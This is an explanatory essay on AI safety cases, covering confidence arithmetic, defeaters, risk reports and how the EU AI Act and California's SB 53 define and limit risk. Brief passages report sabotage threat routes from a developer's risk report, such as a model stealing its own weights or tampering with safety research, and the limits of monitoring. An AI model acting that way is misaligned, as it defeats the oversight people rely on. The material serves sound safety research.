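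Assurance 2.0 partly deals with this by measuring how much the evidence contributes. One measure, named after the philosopher Ellery Eells, subtracts the probability of a claim *C* before the evidence *E* from its probability afterwards:

Eells(*C*, *E*) = P(*C* | *E*) − P(*C*)

The developer in the worked example went from 70% to about 98% confidence that the model can't hack, so its test scores 0.28. A developer that starts at 95% and uses the weaker test, which detects only 60% of models that can hack, also ends at about 98%, but its test scores only 0.03. Both could report 98% confidence, though the second had nearly all of that confidence before testing.

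### Why small doubts add up

To see how confidence in the parts of a safety case affects confidence in the whole, Barrett and colleagues expanded a small piece of the template. The claim in this piece is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline. It depends on seven things:

- Three claims about speed, each with its own evidence. Monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and they take the model offline within one more day.
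- Three assumptions that the evidence is relevant, such as that a successful drill of the emergency procedure represents real conditions.
- One assumption that no time is lost between the steps.

Assurance 2.0 has two ways to combine confidence in the parts. The product method multiplies the probabilities. If each of the seven parts has the same probability *p*, and the developer wants 95% confidence overall, then:

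*p*<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95<sup>1/7</sup> ≈ 0.9927

The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt about each part, 1 − *p*, and subtracts the total from one:

1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* = 1 − 0.05 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.9929

By either method, the developer has to be about 99.3% sure of every part. The methods differ more when confidence is lower:

| Confidence in each of 7 parts | Overall, by product | Overall, by sum of doubts |
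|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | At least 30% |
| 95% | 70% | At least 65% |
| 99% | 93% | At least 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | At least 95% |

Barrett and colleagues expect that 99.3% will be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, especially where people have to judge future events. A complete safety case also has many more parts. With 50 of them, the developer would need to be about 99.9% sure of each.

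Both calculations assume that the claim holds only if all of its parts hold. The product method also assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. They probably aren't here, because the same staff and budget may support both the monitoring and the emergency procedure. The sum of doubts doesn't need independence, though Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of that method too. The probability that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the parts' individual failure probabilities, however the parts are related.

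With seven parts at 95%, the overall confidence could be anywhere from 65%, if no two parts can fail together, to 95%, if they all fail for the same reason. The product method's 70% is one point in that range.

Dropping the conjunction would help much more. Suppose a developer has three independent arguments for the same claim, each 80% likely to be sound, and any one of which would establish the claim. The probability that all three are unsound is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%.

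Anthropic had hoped to argue in roughly this way that its models wouldn't commit catastrophic sabotage. Its three arguments would be that a model wasn't capable of it, that the model didn't intend it, and that people would notice and stop it in time. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains why this didn't quite work for Claude Opus 4. Without monitoring, models could already do "a lot of quite scary things", so the capability argument was dubious. The argument about intentions almost worked, but Anthropic couldn't rule out rare cases where something in the context makes a model act out of character. And neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the monitoring that the third argument needed. None of the three was strong enough alone, so Anthropic had to combine evidence from all of them, which brings back the problem of needing several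 things to be true at once.

### If the argument itself is unsound

A safety case can also fail because its authors left something out or made a mistake in the reasoning. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote about this problem in connection with the argument that a new particle collider wouldn't destroy the Earth. When an argument gives a minute probability of disaster, the probability that the argument is flawed may be much larger. Their formula includes both:

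P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

Here *X* is the disaster, *A* means the argument is sound, and ¬*A* means it isn't. An unsound argument doesn't make the disaster certain, because its conclusion may still be true.

For the hacking model, *X* is a damaging attack within a year. If the developer's argument is sound, the probability is 2 in 10,000. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and that if it isn't, the test provides no evidence and the probability goes back to 30 in 10,000. The overall probability is then (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 30), or 4.8 in 10,000. More than half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. More tests of the same kind could reduce the 2 to almost zero, but the total would still be about 3 in 10,000 unless the tests also made the argument more trustworthy.

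Even a realist has to treat P(*A*) as a credence, because an argument is either sound or unsound. The 4.8 is therefore a degree of belief, and on the objective reading it is only an estimate of the risk.

The hardest term to estimate is P(*X* | ¬*A*), since the developer would have to know what happens when its own reasoning fails. The most cautious option is to assume that the harm is then certain. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance of failure is at most 0.001. In the worst case consistent with that statement, the overall probability of failure is:

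(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.05095

The statement therefore guarantees only that the probability is at most about 5.1%, 51 times the figure in the claim. To guarantee 0.001 overall, the developer would need about 99.91% confidence that the chance is at most 0.0001.

This bound is very pessimistic for most AI systems. A hacking model, for example, doesn't cause a disaster every time its developer's safety case is mistaken. But the bound is a good reason to include an argument about what happens if the main argument fails. If the developer could show that the chance of disaster would be at most 1 in 100 even then, the bound would drop from 5.1% to about 0.15%.

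### What a defeater does to a claim

Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters into rebutting, undermining and undercutting. For the hacking model, the outside team's score of 15 out of 20 is a rebutting defeater, because it is direct evidence against the claim that the model can't do the tasks. A marking script that rejects correct answers is an undermining defeater, because it makes the evidence unreliable. If real attackers get in by guessing passwords, that is an undercutting defeater, because the scores are accurate but don't show that the model can't help.

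In Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. If someone raises a doubt about a claim, that claim and every claim above it, including the top one, are unsupported until that person or the developer resolves the doubt. If the doubt is correct, the claim stays unsupported, or becomes false if the doubt amounted to a denial of the claim. The developer then has to change the system or the argument.

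On the objective reading, an unsupported top claim may still be true, and the developer has only lost its reason to make it. On the epistemic reading, the claim that risk is low becomes false once the evidence no longer supports it, even if nobody has learned anything bad about the model. For example, discovering the broken marking script would make the claim false before anyone rechecked the answers.

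A developer might prefer not to look for defeaters, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing people whose job is to find flaws. Some should work at the company but not on the team that wrote the safety case, and others should be independent. One outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. A reviewer attributed this partly to not sharing the strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

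Barrett and colleagues compare the two sides to a defence lawyer and a prosecutor whose biases roughly cancel. Unlike a defence lawyer, though, an AI developer often controls most of the evidence and decides the verdict, so the arrangement will work only if reviewers can get the information they ask for and someone is willing to act on what they find.

### Can an inability argument be good enough?

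Assurance 2.0 sets an ambitious goal for a safety case. It should give the developer an "indefeasible" justification, meaning that no new information should be able to overturn the decision to deploy. After building the argument, challenging it and assessing any doubts left, the developer should be, in Bloomfield and Rushby's words, "confident no credible doubts remain that could change the decision".

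An indefeasible justification is especially hard to give for an inability argument, because no evaluator can rule out elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet. The developer in the hypothetical case couldn't credibly have claimed one after testing with a single set of tools.

The developer could narrow its claim. "This model can't help a non-expert hack a water company" has no end date and covers every tool anyone will ever build. "No non-expert is likely to get such help from this model before 2 June, while it stays on our servers" is much easier to defend. The developer could test with better tools than it expects attackers to have by then, and take the model offline if it turns out to be wrong. The narrower claim is also more useful for a decision about deployment, provided the developer stops relying on it on 2 June.

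Unforeseen kinds of attack remain a problem. Goemans and colleagues relied on monitoring after release to deal with them. But Barrett and colleagues point out that if there is any doubt about whether the monitoring will work, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the resulting risk. That means estimating the probability and severity of attacks that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can absorb attacks nobody foresaw. That could reduce the damage, but the safety case would then no longer rest only on inability.

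### Do the confidence figures mean anything?

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, studied methods for putting numbers on confidence in safety arguments. They found, according to Barrett and colleagues, that some can produce implausible results. Supporters usually demonstrated the methods with examples, when they should have tested them in controlled experiments or against historical records. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

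Bloomfield and Rushby expect that this criticism doesn't apply to Assurance 2.0, because they calculate probabilities conservatively and only for arguments that people have already judged sound. This answers the criticism only in part, since a conservative calculation can still give the wrong ranking or lead a company to reject a safe system. They also concede that the absolute figures have little significance, and recommend using them only to compare arguments or to decide which doubts to work on first.

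Even comparisons between scores can mislead, because in both of Assurance 2.0's methods, adding a claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. A developer that writes down 50 assumptions can therefore score lower than one that makes the same assumptions but mentions only seven. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the score by hand to reward a more thorough argument, but then the result depends on how generous the assessor is.

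Practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view. To make the starting figures more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues propose asking language models to play a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. Even if the models always gave the same estimate, it could still be wrong.

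Graydon and Holloway's objection seems right for the final number, because nobody has a record of AI safety cases long enough to show whether developers who say "95% confident" are right 95% of the time. The seven-part calculation is still useful because it doesn't depend on such a record. It shows that a developer who claims 95% confidence in a long chain of assumptions has to be almost certain of each one, and reviewers can ask whether the developer is that certain.

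### Safety before the final test

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but a plane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it passed the tests. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and keep revising it until they retire the model.

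*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the safety case should cover the whole system around a model, including its users and the organisations that depend on it. It warns that writing the case can become a bureaucratic exercise without a serious commitment to managing safety. The review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted this danger.

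Starting earlier would help with inability arguments in particular. If the developer had removed most material about software exploits from the training data, and had good evidence that models trained this way rarely learn to hack, it might begin with a 5% probability that the model could hack, instead of 30%. The same result of 0 of 20 would then reduce that probability to about 0.3%, instead of 2%. Removing the data may also have made the model less dangerous, which testing can't do.

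The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate the load on a wing before they build it, while AI developers can't yet predict in much detail what a model will learn from its training. Developers would still depend heavily on testing the finished model, even with a much better account of how they made it.

Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the work into separate documents, such as a safety case for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a developer might choose an architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read, which would weaken the monitoring the developer later relies on.

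### The case for risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt objects to making safety cases the focus. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he writes that he doesn't expect companies to produce serious safety cases that hold up for the risks he worries about most. He also thinks that trying to write one would distort researchers' judgement, because they would be looking for reasons a model is safe, and that this would be worse at a company unlikely to stop even if the argument failed.

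He would rather have each company publish a risk report that collects all the significant evidence, for and against, about current and near-future catastrophic risk at the company. The report would cover incidents, interviews with employees, whether the company kept its commitments, and dangers that there isn't enough evidence to rule out. It wouldn't need to state how high the risk is. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and say publicly whether anything the company had removed was important.

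The report can be used on either reading. Someone who thinks risk is a property of the system can treat the report as evidence about that property, and someone who thinks risk is a state of knowledge can use it to form their own probability. A safety case can't be neutral in this way, because it has to argue for a particular claim.

But a report without a conclusion could let the developer off too easily. If there is little evidence either way, a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop, because the company can't show its model is safe. A risk report on the same model might find no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt raises this objection and agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. He replies that, in practice, an emphasis on safety cases will produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws won't be enough to make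 anyone act. As a compromise, he suggests that companies include a safety case in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticisms apply mainly to safety cases that developers write at the end of development. They argue that in established safety engineering, people collect evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he wants. This addresses the complaint that safety cases distract from gathering evidence, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make the company look good, since a developer can collect evidence selectively throughout development as easily as at the end. Greenblatt's compromise seems better for now because it still makes the developer responsible for a definite claim and gives readers evidence that the developer might have left out of its own argument.

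### What developers have done

Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4, was somewhere between the two. Bowman describes it as reasonably close to a safety case, but says Anthropic called it a risk report because safety cases in other fields often rest on rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI developers don't have. Unlike the reports Greenblatt proposes, it argued for a conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage was very low.

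In about 60 pages, Anthropic set out nine ways the model could start a catastrophe, such as stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research. It then defended a few dozen smaller claims and explained how they made each of the nine unlikely. A separate team at Anthropic and the outside organisation METR reviewed the argument. Both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion.

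The work revealed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine routes. It took about six months, and Anthropic published the report several months after releasing the model. The report could help with later decisions, but Anthropic had decided to deploy without waiting for it.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, listed in its *Research and releases* as "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", starts earlier in a model's life. The Indian Express reports that it covers only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not deployment. OpenAI said it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers can't fully anticipate.

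Under the proposal, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that managers' performance reviews would take the safety case into account. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. The pause is a useful way to treat a possible defeater because it takes effect before anyone has decided whether the alert is correct.

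The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the proposal a good list of aspirations that would be far better than current practice. But he doesn't think completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something blocks it. That makes sense on either reading, since a blocked attempt is evidence about what the model will try next.

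By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. This partly meets Feakins and colleagues' demand for attention throughout a model's life. They would probably still ask whether anyone was responsible for the whole argument, not just for each stage.

### Which claim falls?

When the outside team gets the hacking model to solve 15 of the 20 tasks in July, some parts of the developer's safety case survive. Assuming that 15 is above the threshold, the main claims from the template stand as follows:

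| Claim | After the outside team's result |
|---|---|
| The model scored below the threshold in the developer's tests | Still true |
| The developer elicited as much as attackers foreseeably could | False if the tools were foreseeable in March, otherwise still true |
| The model doesn't perform above the threshold on these tasks | False |
| The model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure | Unsupported, and probably false |
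| Deployment poses no unacceptable risk | Unsupported |

If nobody could have foreseen the tools, the first two claims are true and the third is still false, so the argument had a gap even before the outside team ran its test. The developer could close the gap by making a stronger assumption, such as that no attacker will have better tools during the period the safety case covers, or by limiting the higher-level claims to what a reasonable inquiry supports.

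On the epistemic reading, the top claim is now false because the developer's estimate has risen to 100 in 10,000, above its limit of 50 in 10,000. On the objective reading, the claim is false only if the developer's guess of a 100 in 10,000 chance of an attack is about right. If the real chance is 10 in 10,000, deployment was always acceptable by the developer's standard, although the developer no longer has an argument that shows it.

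The developer should act before it knows which is the case. In the part of a safety case that Barrett and colleagues analysed, staff have up to five days to revise the safety case after they detect a new type of attack, and then take the model offline within a day of the top claim "becoming false". But nobody can observe when a claim about risk becomes false. The trigger for action has to be something staff can see, and when it occurs they should restrict access before they revise the argument.

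In the fuller version of its March report, the developer already promised to restrict access if anyone got the same weights to solve any of the 20 tasks. The developer also needs triggers for changes in the world, such as a theft of the weights or the release of a tool that greatly improves other models' scores on similar tasks. With the second trigger, it might have reopened its safety case when the outside team's tools first appeared, without waiting for anyone to try them on its own model.

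## Which reading do laws and risk thresholds use?

After the outside team gets the hacking model to solve 15 of the 20 tasks, the developer may have to answer to a regulator as well as to its critics. The regulator has to apply the law as written, but legislators have mostly left open what "probability" means, as have the committees that write technical standards.

### Three definitions of risk

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more strictly the more risk they pose. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, which is almost exactly the ISO/IEC guide's definition. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several possible meanings.

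ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management for organisations, defines risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that definitions of this type cover good effects as well as bad ones.

The definitions of risk in ISO 31000 and the AI Act both fit either reading. ISO 31000 sounds closer to the epistemic reading because it uses the word "uncertainty". But a casino that knows the exact odds of its roulette wheel is still uncertain about tonight's takings, and a realist would say that this uncertainty comes from the wheel. The AI Act's definition sounds more objective because the probability of harm could be something engineers measure, but de Finetti, who held that probabilities are degrees of belief, could also have accepted it.

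Some of the other wording in the European rules fits the first reading, and some fits the second. Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", and a judgement depends on what the judge knows. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to ensure that the risks from their models "are acceptable", which sounds like a fact about the models.

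### The probability of what?

A system's risk can also depend on which event the probability refers to. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance of rain, which may mean that it rained on 40% of similar past days, that it will rain for about 40% of the day, or that rain will fall on about 40% of the area. If it will rain for 40% of the day, some rain is almost certain.

For an AI system, the event could be that one particular conversation causes harm, or that at least one conversation causes harm this year. Suppose one conversation in a billion leads to a serious injury and people have three billion conversations with the system each year. The probability of at least one injury in a year is then about 95%. From the same facts, a provider could honestly report a probability of one in a billion while a regulator reports 95%.

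That calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, but they aren't always. After its clean test, the developer of the hacking model was about 98% sure that the model couldn't hack at all. More attackers increase the danger only if the model can hack, so even a thousand more can't raise the developer's probability of a successful attack above about 2%. To scale a probability up from one use to a year of use, a regulator therefore has to know how much of it comes from chance and how much from the developer's uncertainty about a single fact.

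### How a provider could report zero

Even people who agree on the event can assign it different probabilities. Gasiola and colleagues describe a frequentist who gives a probability of zero to any harm missing from the data, and a Bayesian who starts with a prior and so gives that harm a probability above zero. A cautious assessor might report the upper end of a range, and one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation might report the lower end.

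Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation gives it the lowest risk. For example, a provider could adopt the frequentist view and deliberately collect little data, because a harm that nobody has recorded has a frequency of zero. Providers have a motive to do this because the AI Act normally counts certain listed uses of AI as high-risk unless the provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk. The European Commission hasn't given providers a specific method for calculating that risk.

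As an example of how this could work, the table gives three estimates of the model's success rate on the hacking test if it fails every attempt. The last two columns use the same uniform prior as the earlier calculations.

| Attempts, all failures | Observed frequency | Average estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 63% |
| 20 | 0% | 4.5% | 13% |
| 200 | 0% | 0.50% | 1.5% |

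A provider that has seen no successes and has to report only the observed frequency gains nothing by testing more, since further tests could only raise its 0%. If it has to report the upper bound, it can lower that figure by running more tests, as long as they also find no successes. Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make it much harder to hide a lack of testing. A provider that ran only two attempts, both of which failed, would have to report an upper bound of 63% alongside the observed frequency of 0%.

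The label "frequentist" is slightly unfair, because frequentists also calculate upper limits, and theirs for 0 of 20 would be about 14%. A Bayesian estimate can also be made misleadingly low by starting with a tiny prior. The underlying problem is that the provider chooses the method, and may do so after seeing which one gives the lowest number. Publishing several estimates exposes that choice, but a regulator still has to decide which estimate determines how the law treats the system. Gasiola and colleagues don't recommend one, because they think no single interpretation of probability suits every case.

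They also argue that the AI Act relies on probability less than its definition suggests. Legislators seem to have considered first how badly a system could interfere with people's rights, and only then how likely this was. For instance, with some exceptions, the Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, regardless of how probable harm is. Whether probability is in the mind or in the world makes no difference to a rule like this, but it matters when a provider argues that its system is too unlikely to cause harm to count as high-risk.

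### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Regulators in other industries often set a numerical limit on risk, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

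AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every company policy in METR's original August 2024 review used them. Lawmakers and regulators have followed. Under the part of the EU code that covers the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

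Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly limit what people care about. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its finished model poses is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

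Turning a risk threshold into a capability threshold requires a risk model, an account of the steps that lead from a capability to a harm. Suppose analysts estimate the yearly chance of a damaging attack on a water company based on how many of 20 hacking tasks an AI model solves with the best available tools. They put it at 20 in 10,000 for a model that solves 5 tasks, 50 in 10,000 for one that solves 10, and 100 in 10,000 for one that solves 15. A developer that accepts a risk of at most 50 in 10,000 would then set its capability threshold at 10 tasks.

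The developer's staff can now check a score instead of arguing about a probability each time. But the threshold of 10 tasks still depends on uncertain estimates about attackers. If the analysts' estimates are all half of what they should be, a model that solves 10 tasks poses a risk of 100 in 10,000. The threshold should also change when water companies improve their defences, even if the model hasn't changed.

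A capability threshold fits the objective reading fairly well, because a model either can or can't solve 10 tasks with good enough tools. Staff can only infer whether it can from tests.

The AI Act also uses a threshold that requires no tests. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. Training compute is easy to measure, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed this threshold within a few years.

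### What does "at most 1 in 10,000" limit?

Suppose that a regulator borrows the British nuclear figure and allows a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per year of a damaging attack on a water company. After the March test, the developer of the hacking model was about 98% sure that the chance of an attack was zero and about 2% sure that it was 100 in 10,000. Whether the model complies depends on which number the regulator compares with the limit:

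| Number compared with the limit | Value, in 10,000 per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chance itself | 100, if the developer's guess about attackers is right | Fails |
| The most probable value of the chance | 0 | Passes |
| The average of the possible values | 2 | Fails |
| The 95% upper bound | 0 | Passes |
| The 99% upper bound | 100 | Fails |

All five describe the same model on the same day. The model passes even under the seemingly cautious 95% upper bound, because the developer is 98% sure that the chance is zero. That bound ignores how bad things would be in the remaining 2% of cases.

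An upper bound can also be the stricter test. The panel's average of 18 in 10,000 is within the developer's limit of 50 in 10,000. But the panel thought there was an 18% chance that the model could hack, so the 95% upper bound is 100 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on "estimated" risk, which rules out the first row. This seems sensible, because no regulator can observe the chance itself. But they don't specify which estimate a company should use, and "best estimate" could mean either the most probable value or the average.

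For a rare catastrophe, the average is usually the better choice because it gives some weight to unlikely but very dangerous possibilities. A regulator that also wants to reward testing could add an upper bound at a stated level of confidence. The regulator would have to state whose estimate counts and whether the limit applies to one model or to all of them together. If ten companies each release a model that poses a separate risk of 1 in 10,000, the public faces a risk of about 10 in 10,000.

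### Uncertainty in the EU code

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, although the European Commission doesn't treat following it as conclusive evidence. Companies that follow its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, must estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They can give the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of percentages, or a single word such as "moderate", which is hardly more informative than "low risk".

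The code is stricter about the doubts behind the estimate. Companies have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin has to take account of three kinds of problem:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the evaluators elicited too little or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
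- People may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

If companies applied this seriously, a developer with several overturned results would have to leave a wider margin for its next model. But the code doesn't specify how wide, so two companies with the same evidence could leave very different margins.

By the time it releases a model, a company normally has to give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It has to update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification, such as access to additional tools, a larger computing budget or better evaluation methods. The outside team's result of 15 of 20 would clearly count. The release of the team's tools might count even before anyone tried them on the model,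 if the company could see that they made its March test out of date.

These triggers suit the epistemic reading, because they depend on what the company has reason to believe. Another rule fits the objective reading better. A company has to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, but not if a model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, the tools and access it has) are unchanged. The hacking model's weights never changed, so unless new tools built by outsiders count as a change in affordances, its developer might be exempt from the regular update even after the old test had stopped being reliable.

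Other parts of the code narrow this gap. Companies have to keep running lighter tests and monitoring their models after release. In most cases they also have to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. If a company can no longer find the risks acceptable, it has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

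### False statements under SB 53

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The rule doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

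So a later test that proves a statement false doesn't automatically make the developer liable. But the exemption requires both good faith and reasonableness. A sincere statement isn't exempt if the developer had no reasonable basis for it, and a defensible statement isn't exempt if the developer didn't believe it. If the rule covered the hacking model, it would probably apply to the developer's possible statements as follows:

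| Statement and evidence | False or misleading? | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot hack", after three teams tested it for months | False | Probably |
| "The model cannot hack", after an afternoon with one prompt | False | Probably not, even if sincere |
| "We found no evidence that the model can hack", after an afternoon with one prompt | True, but perhaps misleading | Only if it was reasonable not to mention how little testing there was |
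| "We found no evidence that the model can hack", when another team at the company had some | False | No, if the authors knew. Otherwise it depends on whether they should have asked |

The law combines the two readings. Whether a statement about the model's abilities is false depends on the model, but liability also depends on what the developer knew and could reasonably have found out. The law doesn't define "reasonable", so courts may have to decide whose knowledge within a company counts and how much testing is enough.

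The definition of catastrophic risk also depends on knowledge. It covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If nobody could have foreseen the outside team's tools in March, the developer could argue that the danger from those tools wasn't legally a catastrophic risk. The developer's statement that there was no such risk would then have been true, and the developer wouldn't need the exemption.

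The definition also covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a data analyst used the model's help to break into a water company but directed each step, the attack might fall outside the definition. Even a careless false statement about that danger might not break this rule.

The legislature softened the rule before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the changes included the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

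A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the rule still gives companies a reason not to talk about catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement someone might later call misleading. This worry seems fair for interviews and blog posts, but it applies less to model releases, when large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The exemption also protects careful developers who turn out to be wrong, though they may not want to rely on it in court.

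A bigger weakness is that SB 53 may not require a developer to correct a report when later evidence contradicts it. The law requires a new report when a developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The hacking model hasn't been modified, and the rule on false statements doesn't clearly oblige the developer to correct its March report in July. After seeing the outside team's result, the developer could hardly repeat "the model cannot hack", because that would no longer be reasonable, but it might be able to leave the old statement uncorrected on its website. Under the EU code, it would have to update its report to the AI Office.

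### Where the rules stand in November 2026

The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws that took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, supports this approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

California is still working out how to apply its law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists unsettled questions such as how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies and argues that California needs a stronger system for checking companies' claims. On 18 November the state recommended further legislation that would include safety standards and continuing oversight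 of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

In the EU, the requirements for general-purpose models already apply to new models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Gasiola and colleagues see the most room for risk hacking in the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay gives the Commission time to tell providers which probability they should report.
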